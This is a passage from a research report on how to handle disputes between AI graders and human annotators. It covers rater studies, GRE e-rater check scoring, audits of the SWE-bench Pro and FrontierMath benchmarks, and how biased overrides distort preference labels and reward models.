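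The main results cover the same 280 low-confidence sentences as before. The table shows how often individual raters were right. The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

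The paper gives the unassisted group's value as 69.3% in a chart caption but as 67.3% throughout the statistical appendix. Only 67.3% fits the two right-hand columns.

The display of search results with evidence was the only one that significantly raised raters' overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, raters did much worse than they would have alone. On the sentences the AI got wrong, a verdict with only a confidence score also made raters significantly worse, while the drop for a verdict alone was not statistically significant.

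Search results without selected quotes made almost no difference (68.7%). The debate group scored 64.9%, slightly below the unassisted group. The debate raters had twice as much text to read as anyone else and may have skipped it.

Warnings and the offer of extra pay didn't solve the problem. The instructions told raters several times that the AI could be misleading. In a follow-up, raters could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

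The advantage of the evidence display is less certain than it looks in the table. The display wasn't significantly better than most of the others, and the best of nine results is usually partly luck. When the researchers tested it again with more ratings per sentence, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and their majority vote 84.5% of the time. The combined system, using these votes for the uncertain sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest, was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% when it used the original unassisted votes.

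Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice, because the second run was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later wave, all the groups came from this more practised pool. Individual raters scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences without help, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those without help.

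| Combined system in the later wave | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Raters with everything | 88.9% |

### When to show the expert the objection

These raters were crowdworkers checking facts, not senior experts settling disputes, so applying the results to adjudication is an inference. But when a grader wrongly disputes a human label, the expert has to resist its argument, just as the raters had to when the AI was wrong. The raters were worst at this when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict.

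The next table applies the raters' accuracy to disputes. Each column heading is the share of disputed labels that are wrong, and the columns cover the range in which objections went to an expert in the earlier cost example.

| What the reviewer sees | 22% wrong | 45% wrong | 78% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 64% | 66% | 69% |
| Item and evidence | 67% | 71% | 76% |
| Item, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 54% | 63% | 77% |

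Showing the expert the grader's full argument works better than showing the evidence alone only if more than about 74% of the grader's objections are right. A team whose grader is that reliable is already close to overriding labels without a review.

Showing reviewers the grader's argument also inflates the team's estimate of how often the grader's objections are right. If 45% of disputed labels are wrong, reviewers who see the reasoning and verdict would side with the grader in about 69% of disputes. The team would record that figure as the grader's objection precision and might loosen its override rule. If reviewers saw only the evidence, the figure would be about 56%, which is still too high but much closer to 45%.

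Experts will make fewer mistakes than these raters, so the differences should be smaller. The later wave suggests that skilled people gain little from AI evidence and can still do worse after seeing a verdict. A property lawyer should therefore start with the lease and the two summaries. If the lease is long, software can mark every passage about ending it early, because marking only the fee would hint at the objection.

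The fourth step reveals the rationale because it may point to a clause on another page that the lawyer missed. An expert who then changes the ruling should cite the passage that justifies the change. The team should measure the grader against the first ruling and use the second as the label.

A team can also test its experts by attaching false objections to some items with known answers and counting how often the experts change a correct ruling. It should tell them beforehand that it does this.

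### How often experts disagree

The 95% expert accuracy assumed in the cost example may be too high. Cecil and Freedman recruited general practitioners at $130 an hour through a platform that checks professional certificates. When two of these experts ruled on the same section, they agreed 81% of the time (114 cases). Two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time (203 cases).

The experts' 81% agreement is barely above chance. They found an error in 89% of these judgments, and two people who said "error" that often at random would agree 80% of the time. Both experts found no error in only two of the 114 cases. The fact-checkers agreed a little more often than the 62% expected by chance.

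These sections were already disputed, so they were harder than average. Experts in an adjudication queue also see mostly disputed items, so this test is more relevant to their work than one on ordinary items.

On some questions, more expertise may not produce a stable answer. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), one of the researchers, who wasn't an expert in the field, and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items blind. Their agreement was only a little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.17. Two leading AI models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.60 on those items, so a team that looked only at the models would have thought the labels were fairly clear.

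### One expert, two or a panel

One expert is enough for most training labels. The table shows when extra reviews are worth paying for, assuming that each review costs $10, experts make mistakes independently, and a third expert decides whenever the first two differ.

| Accuracy of each expert | Wrong rulings with one expert | Wrong rulings with two and a tie-breaker | Extra reviews pay if a wrong label costs more than |
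|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.7% | $256 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | $164 |
| 80% | 20% | 10.4% | $138 |

When a wrong label costs $60, one expert is the better choice in every row. Two experts are better for the test labels worth about $700 in the earlier example. The extra reviews are worth less if the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

A compromise that requires fewer rulings, as in a random audit, is to ask for a second blind ruling only when the first expert overturns the human label. The second ruling is most useful when the label was probably right. Among labels with a 15% chance of being wrong, 23% of the changes made by a 95% accurate expert would be mistakes, compared with 6% among labels with a 45% chance of being wrong.

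A panel makes sense when people with different training notice different faults. In the study by Cecil and Freedman, medical experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of judgments. The experts were twice as likely to find an error where the fact-checkers found none as the reverse. A doctor may notice problems from clinical experience that published sources don't settle, while a fact-checker may find a source that contradicts what a doctor remembers. If a panel still splits after discussion, its members should record the split rather than add votes until one side wins.

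### Using the rulings to improve the guidelines

A corrected label fixes one item. The reason for the correction can prevent others.

| Reason | In the lease example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The annotator skipped the sentence about the fee | Corrects the label, and checks the workload if slips are common |
| Unclear guideline | The guidelines don't say whether a short summary may leave out a fee | Writes a rule and rechecks similar labels |
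| Missing expertise | The annotator mistook the fee for a refundable deposit | Sends such clauses to people with legal training |
| Legitimate disagreement | Two lawyers understand the clause alike but differ on whether brevity or detail serves the tenant better | Records that there is no single correct label |

Sorting disputes by cause can show that most of them have the same one. *Cited but Unused* found in an early blind round that annotators disagreed with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 items, and that 15 of those disagreements had a single cause. It changed the labelling protocol before the next round. Reviewing the 18 items one at a time would have fixed them but not prevented more disagreements with the same cause.

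Some apparent mistakes by annotators come from experts applying a different rule. Cecil and Freedman had told their first annotators that checking references wasn't part of the task, and their section-level form had no category for missing information. But the medical experts who adjudicated sometimes counted both as errors. Of the sections in which they found an error, 21% had comments about citations and 22% had comments about missing information. More training wouldn't have helped annotators who were following their instructions. The team would have to decide which rule it wants and give it to both annotators and experts.

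*StemBind* (2026), a set of visual reasoning puzzles, gives a rule and a fallback for each type of dispute. If annotators disagree about which operation a puzzle requires, they choose the simplest one that solves it, and send the puzzle to the expert if the choice is still unclear. If they disagree about the correct option, they shuffle the options and check the answer again, then remove options that can be guessed by a shortcut. With rules like these, annotators can settle routine disputes themselves.

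A new rule applies to old labels too, including those the grader never disputed. If the team decides that a lease summary must mention any fee, it should search the labeled summaries for any that leave one out. The team should also record which version of the guidelines each labeler used, so that it can find outdated labels.

Annotators should get the expert's reason and the relevant passage, but not the grader's verdict. If they hear only which labels the grader disputed, they may learn to predict the grader, and the number of disputes would fall even if the labels were no better. For the same reason, a team shouldn't pay or rank annotators by how often they agree with the grader. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* paid its professional team a fixed fee and publicly promised not to change any label to improve agreement with a model.

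As annotators improve, the team also has to measure objection precision again before it overrides any more labels. In the DeepMind experiments, the accuracy of individual unassisted raters on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last waves.

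## What rules have been used in practice?

Testing companies dealt with disagreements between automated graders and human raters long before AI developers did. Since 2008, a computer program has checked the human raters who score essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate and business schools. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the test, has published its rule for handling disagreements and much of the evidence behind it. Two corrections of AI test sets in 2026 followed a similar pattern, but the published accounts are less detailed.

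### A second reader when the machine disagrees

At the time of ETS's studies, each test taker wrote two essays, one giving a view on an issue and one assessing an argument. Trained raters scored each essay for overall quality on a six-point scale. Under the older rule, two raters scored every essay and ETS averaged their scores. If the scores differed by more than a point, a third rater scored the essay and ETS averaged the two closest scores.

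*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes the rule that replaced this one, known as *check scoring*. One person scores the essay, and so does e-rater, a program that ETS trained on thousands of human-scored essays. E-rater measures features such as grammar, vocabulary and organization, and adds them up using fixed weights. If the two scores are within half a point, the human score is final. Otherwise, a second person scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. If the two human scores differ by more than a point, a third person scores the essay, according to *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014).

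ETS escalates an essay for a second reading whenever e-rater's score differs from the human score by more than half a point. E-rater's score never overrides the human score or counts toward the final score.

Some chapters in the same volume instead describe the trigger as any mismatch between the human score and e-rater's rounded score. This is equivalent because human raters give whole numbers. For example, a human score of 4 matches a machine score of 4.4, which rounds to 4, but not 4.6, which rounds to 5.

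ETS expected about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human score. A test taker's two essays would then need about 2.9 human readings on average instead of at least 4, a reduction of about 28%.

These objection rates are very high because the threshold is narrow. Two human raters could differ by a whole point without anyone rereading the essay. ETS let the machine differ from a human by only half a point because, at that setting, the final scores showed no worrying differences for any group of test takers. In the earlier cost example, disputes between neighbouring positions on a scale weren't worth reviewing. ETS does review them, which makes sense if a one-point error does more harm in an admissions test than in training labels.

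ETS also uses *advisory flags* to pick out essays that e-rater shouldn't score, such as those that are very repetitive or of unsuitable length. In tests, the flags caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human raters had given a zero. Only about 1% of issue essays and 3% of argument essays needed a second human score because of the flags.

The need for such flags became clear when ETS invited writing experts to fool an early version of e-rater. The experts wrote 30 essays designed to score too high, and 26 did. They also wrote 24 designed to score too low, and 10 did. Repeating paragraphs several times was especially effective, so later versions send essays with this kind of repetition straight to human raters.

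### Using the machine as a check or counting its score

ETS could have averaged e-rater's score with the human one instead. In 2004, Brent Bridgeman compared the options using data from 5,950 people who had taken the test twice. Bridgeman measured how closely different ways of scoring one sitting matched the person's total from the other, which used at least four human ratings.

| How each essay was scored | Within half a point of the target | Within one point |
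|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person combined with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

Using e-rater as a check achieved about 70% of the improvement that a second reader on every essay would bring. Counting e-rater's score did slightly better than using two human readers, and it needed no second readings. It beat the check by 2.2 percentage points, or about 130 of the 5,950 people. ETS chose the check, which on this evidence was more expensive and slightly less accurate than counting e-rater's score.

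An older study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students was less favourable to the machine. It compared essay scores with the quality of writing the students had done for their courses. The correlation was 0.31 for one human rater, 0.33 for one rater combined with e-rater, and 0.38 for two raters. For grades in courses with a lot of writing, the correlations were 0.29, 0.33 and 0.34. Adding a second human rater raised the correlation more than adding e-rater did, though only slightly more for course grades.

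Bridgeman gives one reason to keep the machine out of the final score: score users may be uncomfortable with it. ETS found a stronger reason when it compared scores for different groups of test takers.

### Acceptance criteria and group differences

ETS had set conditions that e-rater had to meet before it could replace a human rater. Williamson, Xi and Breyer set them out in 2012 as a general framework for automated scoring. The numerical limits, as ETS applied them to the GRE, were:

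| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Correlation between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Drop in either measure compared with two human raters | At most 0.10 |
| Difference between average machine and human scores, all test takers | At most 0.15 standard deviations |
| The same difference within any group | At most 0.10 standard deviations |

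Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each gap between scores by its square, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. ETS also checked whether the program measured the intended skills, whether its scores predicted outside results such as grades, and how reported scores would change if the program replaced a rater.

ETS applied these criteria to more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007. Across all test takers, e-rater met them easily. On issue essays, its scores correlated better with a human rater's than two human raters' scores did with each other. Its average scores were within 0.02 standard deviations of the human average.

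In the group comparison, however, e-rater's scores for test takers in China were up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than the human scores on issue essays. Its scores for African American test takers were up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than the human scores on argument essays.

A later study used issue essays from 2009 and 2010:

| Group | Essays | Average human score | Average e-rater score | Gap in standard deviations |
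|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

Language alone probably doesn't explain the gap for China, because there is no such gap for Taiwan. ETS's researchers suspected that coaching schools in mainland China taught students to memorize long passages of correct but generic prose, which human raters marked down and e-rater did not. Expert raters also rescored 403 essays by African American test takers and test takers from China and Taiwan, on which the human and e-rater scores had differed most. Their review suggested that e-rater was too lenient on language errors and gave too much credit for length and sometimes too little for content. The issue essays from China were longer than average and contained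 more language errors.

Averaging the two scores on every essay would have raised the Chinese group's average by about 0.2 points. Under check scoring, the same bias mainly leads to extra human readings. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) tested this in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* by adding a bias to the program. The need for further human scores rose by 5% to 8%, but the agreement of the final writing scores improved, presumably because more essays had a second reader.

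A biased check can still affect the final score, because it influences which human mistakes get a second look. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, but e-rater gives it 3.6 because it is long. If the first rater gives it a 4, the gap is 0.4 and the 4 stands. If the first rater gives it a 2, the gap is 1.6, so a second person reads the essay, gives it a 3, and the final score is 2.5. Raters who make these two errors equally often would produce an average of 3.25 instead of 3. ETS found no group differences of concern under check scoring, so the effect was probably small in practice.

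Check scoring also left ETS without some of the data it needed to test the rule. Once the rule was in use, only essays with a large gap between the human and e-rater scores received a second human score. The researchers who studied the 2009 and 2010 essays therefore had to compare e-rater with a single human score, and couldn't measure how often two people agreed on ordinary essays. Having a second person score a small random sample of undisputed essays would have provided the missing data.

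### Which GRE rule applies now

Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* that the machine's score should count. They described the check rule as still in use at the time.

ETS's current public documents don't show whether it has made the change. *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* and *Interpreting Your GRE® Scores* (2026) both mention that essays receive an e-rater score, but neither gives a threshold or explains how ETS combines that score with the human one.

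Companies that advise applicants are more specific. According to PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, ETS averages the human and machine scores when they "closely agree", and otherwise has a second person score the essay and averages the two human scores. Inspira Advantage (2026) gives the same account. ETS has therefore probably switched to counting the machine's score, but these are secondary sources and ETS's own pages don't confirm it.

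If the switch has happened, it changes little for disputed essays, because under both rules a second person reads the essay and the machine's score is dropped. It changes the scoring of undisputed essays, where e-rater's score would now count. If "closely agree" still means within half a point, averaging can move an essay's score by at most a quarter of a point. That is small for one essay, but a bias in e-rater could push a whole group's scores in the same direction.

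Other tests give the machine more power. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite the Duolingo English Test as one that scores writing by machine alone.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro tests how well AI models write software. It gives a model an existing project and a description of a change, then runs hidden tests on the model's code. These tests serve as the answer key, so a faulty test has the same effect as a wrong label. By the time OpenAI published its audit in July 2026, the top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

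As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment, which was that 200 tasks were broken.
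- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view before they saw the AI's analysis, and passed disagreements and uncertain cases on for further review. This route found 249 broken tasks.

OpenAI doesn't list the rejected flags, but by subtraction the researcher rejected 86 (30%) and the engineers rejected 37 (13%). The filter's precision was therefore 70% by the researcher's judgment and 87% by the engineers'. In the earlier cost example, overriding was worthwhile above 78.3%, so only the engineers' judgments would have supported an override rule.

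OpenAI also reports that "not broken" was never the most common human label on a flagged task, but it is unclear which tasks count as flagged. If they are the 200 that the first review called broken, the engineers confirmed all of them and found 49 more among the 86 that the researcher had cleared. If they are all 286, it is hard to see why the engineers counted only 249 as broken.

The reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) for the agents and the researcher. Such tests inflate models' scores, so a correction that relied only on the agent review would have left more of these faults in place.

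OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which is between the two reviews' results of 27.4% and 34.1%. It doesn't report reviewing the 445 tasks that the filter passed. If 5% of those were also broken, that would add about 22 tasks, or three percentage points.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, independently audited the whole set and found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", since a task with weak tests is broken but can still be solved. If we leave out the tasks whose main fault was weak tests, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

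OpenAI responded to its findings by withdrawing its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and advising developers to examine the benchmark's results carefully. It didn't announce a corrected version.

### Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains it with funding from OpenAI. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after "a thorough human review".

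The corrected version appeared on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

| Part of the set | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI doesn't say who made the final decisions or how many flags the reviewers rejected. The 42% doesn't measure the AI's precision, because it is a share of all problems, not of the flagged ones. It is also higher than the third that Epoch AI announced in May, so at least 30 or so of the affected problems were not among those originally flagged for fatal errors. A later AI check or the human reviewers may have found them, or the errors in them may have been less serious.

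The correction also suggests that random audits can miss many errors. Epoch AI had earlier arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in only about 1 problem in 20. If the true rate was already 42%, those reviewers caught about one faulty problem in eight. The two figures may use different definitions of an error, and Epoch AI may have added problems in between. But a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so a second reader could plausibly miss many mistakes. To recognize errors in very hard items, an auditor may need to solve the problem from scratch or check possible faults flagged by an AI model.

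Epoch AI kept the first version available alongside the second, so anyone can see how much the corrections change a model's score.

### Preference labels

No AI developer or annotation company appears to have published a rule for handling disputes between an AI grader and a preference annotator. The closest descriptions are in research papers. In *Cheems*, Wen and colleagues describe a chain of reviewers, but it handled disagreements between people. In RLTHF, Xu and colleagues automatically reversed the most suspect labels, but those labels came from GPT-4o.

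Companies may well have such rules and keep them private. If so, a developer who buys preference labels can't tell whether the supplier's software has overridden some of them unless the supplier also provides the original labels.

The table compares the cases. "If nobody reviews the item" covers items that the rule doesn't send to a person.

| Case | What triggers a review | Who decides | If nobody reviews the item | Audit of the rule |
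|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE, check scoring | Human and e-rater scores differ by more than half a point | A second person, whose score ETS averages with the first; another person if they differ by more than a point | First human score stands | Group comparisons and tests before adoption; no second human score for undisputed essays afterwards |
| GRE, as PrepScholar and Inspira Advantage describe it | The two scores don't "closely agree" | A second person, whose score ETS averages with the first | ETS averages the human and machine scores | ETS studied counting the machine's score before 2017; no current audit found |
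| SWE-bench Pro | Automated filter flags a likely fault | A researcher in one review, five engineers per task in the other | Task counts as sound | Two reviews of the flagged tasks; none reported for the rest |
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review flags an error; possibly other triggers | Epoch AI promised human review but doesn't say who decided | Problem apparently stays as it was | Earlier random second reviews, which found far fewer errors; none reported for the correction |
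| Preference labels | No published rule found | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

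## What is lost when a grader's preference replaces a correct human label?

When a grader wrongly overrides a human label, the dataset gains one error. These errors often follow a pattern, so a large training set is less able to absorb them than annotators' unrelated slips, which it mostly absorbs. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe the biases of LLM judges as stable preferences for surface features such as length and style, not random noise. In one of their examples, a small change that kept the losing answer's content the same reversed a judge's verdict.

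### Random errors and errors in one direction

Suppose a team has 100,000 comparisons, each between a longer and a shorter answer. The longer one is better in half of them, and annotators pick the better answer 90% of the time, whatever its length. An AI grader then replaces 5,000 correct labels, or 5% of the total. In one case, the replaced labels are random. In the other, the grader favours longer answers, so every replacement changes a correct choice of the shorter answer to the longer one.

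To keep the arithmetic simple, let the reward model's score depend on only two things. The better answer gets an advantage q, and the longer answer gets a bonus b. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

q + b = log-odds that the label favours the better answer when it is longer,

q − b = log-odds that the label favours the better answer when it is shorter.

| Labels | Better answer chosen when it is longer | Better answer chosen when it is shorter | q | b | Predicted preference for the longer of two equally good answers |
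|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 0 | 50% |
| 5% replaced at random | 85% | 85% | 1.73 | 0 | 50% |
| 5% replaced, always towards the longer answer | 90% | 80% | 1.79 | 0.41 | 60% |

The random errors make the reward model less certain which answer is better but don't bias it on length. The one-sided errors train it to give the longer answer an extra 0.41 points, so it scores that answer higher whenever the shorter one's quality advantage is less than about 23% of the usual gap.

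With one-sided replacements, the bonus b stays at 0.41 however large the dataset. With random replacements, chance alone would typically produce a bonus of about 0.009 in either direction, and a hundred times as many comparisons would cut that to 0.0009. Training a chatbot against this reward model can make the problem worse, because the chatbot can get the bonus on every prompt by padding its answers.

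An audit that only counts errors would miss the difference, since both altered datasets contain 15,000 wrong labels. Suppose the biased grader also corrects 5,000 of the annotators' mistakes, divided evenly between long and short answers. Half of its overrides are now right, and the dataset has 10,000 wrong labels, the same number as before the grader was used. But b rises to 0.60, and the reward model predicts that people will prefer the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. This is the main reason to assign a larger penalty to a silent replacement, as the earlier example did.

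Human errors can also run mostly in one direction. Nahum and colleagues trained a small classifier on the original factual-consistency labels and examined the test items whose labels experts had changed. The right answer was "consistent" for 58% of those items, but the classifier gave that answer for only 36%. It had apparently learned the original annotators' tendency to call consistent texts inconsistent. The researchers also hired crowdworkers, who erred the other way. When all three workers called a text consistent, the original and corrected labels were both "inconsistent" 37.9% of the time. A grader could reduce either bias if its own errors ran in a different direction, so a team needs to measure the direction of both the human errors and the grader's.

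### A grader that rejects too much

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how one-sided a grader can be. They collected questions about South Korean fire-safety law, along with the National Fire Agency's official answers. GPT-4o answered the questions and graded its own answers as correct or incorrect. Two of the researchers then independently rated answers with the official answer and the relevant law in front of them, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa = 0.88).

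| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader disagreed with people on 11.7% of answers, and in 92% of those disagreements it rejected an answer that people had accepted. Replacing the human label with the grader's in every disagreement would lower the share of answers labelled correct from 72.0% to 62.1%. Reversing the same number of labels at random would lower it only to about 67%, because changes in the two directions would partly cancel out.

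Many of the wrong rejections occurred because the official answers were often brief and the grader, using them as the standard, tended to reject answers that gave more detail. A reward model trained on its verdicts might therefore learn to avoid useful detail, which is roughly the opposite of the length bias in the example. The grader's instructions probably contributed, since they required answers to be correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official one. The study uses the raters' judgments as the ground truth, but the raters were not fire-safety lawyers, so some of the 10.8% may be their mistakes.

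GPT-4o is an old model, and newer graders can be one-sided in the other direction. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three recent models to rate explanations given to people whose requests a system had denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and those ratings barely separated good explanations from bad ones. If such a grader overrode human labels, it would mostly delete faults that people had found. The results also depended heavily on the question. GPT-6 Luna's ratings had an AUROC of 0.62 when it rated correctness, but 0.97 when it rated whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. A team therefore can't assume that a bias it measured under one set of instructions will hold under another.

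### Testing a grader on labels it has changed

Overrides also distort later tests of the grader. When software replaces a test-set label with the grader's verdict, the grader will agree with the new label, so its score rises by one correct answer even if the override was wrong.

Suppose three graders and the human labels are each right on 95% of items. Grader 1 overrides every label it disputes. Grader 2 belongs to the same model family, and its errors have a correlation of 0.44 with Grader 1's, the average Kohli found for such pairs on one dataset. Grader 3's errors are unrelated to theirs.

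| | Score on the human labels | Score after Grader 1's overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 90.5% | 100% |
| Grader 2, same family | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Grader 3, unrelated errors | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The graders are equally good, and the labels are still 95% accurate. But a buyer using the changed test set would choose Grader 1 and rank its relative above an equally accurate competitor. An independent human annotator who was right 95% of the time would also score 90.5% and look worse than the software.

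The same circularity affects quality monitoring. Once the labels match Grader 1's output, its objection rate falls to zero, which a team might take as a sign that the labels have improved. If the team trains its next grader on the changed labels, the new grader will learn Grader 1's mistakes and repeat them when it checks the next batch.

Expert review solves part of the problem. In the audit by Nahum and colleagues, experts judged labels blind, but they reviewed only those the ensemble had disputed, so their corrections could only raise the ensemble's score. After the corrections, GPT-4, which was half of the ensemble, rose from third to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth.

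Circularity probably doesn't explain most of that change. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and a newer version of Mistral were not in the ensemble used for the audit, yet their AUROC rose by 12% to 15%, about as much as that of GPT-4 and PaLM2, which were. The newer models may share some errors with the ensemble, but a purely circular gain should have been larger for the ensemble's members.

### Disagreement that is not an error

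An override also destroys information when two competent people would choose different answers and neither is wrong. For example, the two lawyers read the lease clause the same way but disagree about how detailed the summary should be.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points and three AI judges gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The candidate had reached an acceptable conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. The examiner who gave 1 point thought this omission left almost nothing to credit, while the one who gave 7 thought the candidate had relied on the section implicitly. Although the AI scores look accurate against the human average of 5.3, replacing the 1 with 5.5 would hide the examiners' disagreement about how serious the omission was, which the exam board most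 needs to resolve.

Asking annotators for reasons helps separate errors from real disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had annotators explain their labels for 500 sentence pairs, then judge whether each label and explanation made sense. If two different labels both have sound explanations, the annotators disagree legitimately. If an annotator later rejects their own explanation, the label was probably a mistake. GPT-4 told the two apart better than the other automatic methods, but not as well as people did. A preference form could ask for a one-sentence explanation on a sample of items, for experts to use when they adjudicate.

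A rating form that allows only one answer can create disputes. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied items for which a rater considers more than one rating reasonable but has to choose one. People and models can choose differently even when they consider the same ratings reasonable. An annotator who finds both lease summaries acceptable may pick A, while a grader with the same view picks B, and the team records an objection. The researchers recommend letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable. In their experiments, choosing a grader by its agreement with forced single choices could lead to one that performed about 30% worse.

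Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much disagreement depends on the form of the label. They had 33 graduate students label 720 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data twice, once by choosing between the two answers and once by rating each from 1 to 5. Two students labelled each comparison.

| Comparison | Same choice | One chose an answer, the other "no preference" | Opposite choices |
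|---|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing between the answers | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| One person, choosing and then rating | 60% | 28% | 12% |

Two people chose opposite answers in about one in five comparisons, and the same person reversed their preference 12% of the time when the form changed. Some of these reversals were surely slips, but they show that a second opinion that contradicts the label is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

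The format also changed which comparisons divided people. Only about a quarter of the comparisons with strong disagreement in one format had strong disagreement in the other. A team therefore can't make a permanent list of ambiguous comparisons and let the grader override the human labels on the rest.

The language models in the study disagreed with one another on mostly different items than people did, with an overlap of less than 7%. They agreed with one another much more than people did, with a kappa of about 0.8 compared with about 0.4. The models are now old and had at most 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones produced labels closer to the human ones, so current graders may track human disagreement better. But high agreement among graders would not show that an item has only one reasonable answer.

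### Whose preferences an override removes

Suppose 70% of tenants prefer detailed lease summaries and 30% prefer short ones. If annotators' preferences split the same way, they will choose the detailed summary in about 700 of 1,000 similar comparisons. The reward model will then learn an advantage of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for detail, which correctly represents the split.

A grader that always predicts the majority's choice will dispute the other 300 labels. If software overrides them, all 1,000 labels favour detail, and the reward model learns that everyone wants it. Experts who ask only which answer most people prefer would approve every override, and the preferences of 30% of tenants would disappear from the data.

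Earlier research cited by Dsouza and Kovatchev argues that majority voting among annotators has a similar effect. They also cite a method that learns separate preferences for different kinds of user, which beat existing approaches by 10% to 25%. That method needs the minority's labels, so it can't work if a grader has removed them from the data.

Software that corrects the grader can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues propose reversing a judge's verdict when the difference between the two answers looks unlike the differences people have approved before. They represent each difference as a vector and first discard human-approved examples that point away from the average. They filter each type of question separately to avoid losing uncommon topics. However, their proof that the method works assumes that the improvements people like all point in roughly the same direction. If some people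 want brevity and others want detail, this assumption fails, and the smaller group's preferences may look like noise.

None of these studies breaks down overrides by annotators' backgrounds, so we don't know which groups lose the most. In the GRE data, the gap between e-rater's scores and human scores varied widely across groups, which is a reason to check. Annotators who write a minority dialect or work in an unusual profession may also face more objections to choices that people like them would support.

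### What automatic correction has achieved

Correct overrides improve data, and some experiments show clear gains without a person deciding each case. Nahum and colleagues trained small classifiers on the four factual-consistency datasets, using up to 840 items from each. They flagged training labels that the ensemble disputed with confidence above a threshold, then either removed those items or flipped their labels. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen items. They averaged the results over five runs.

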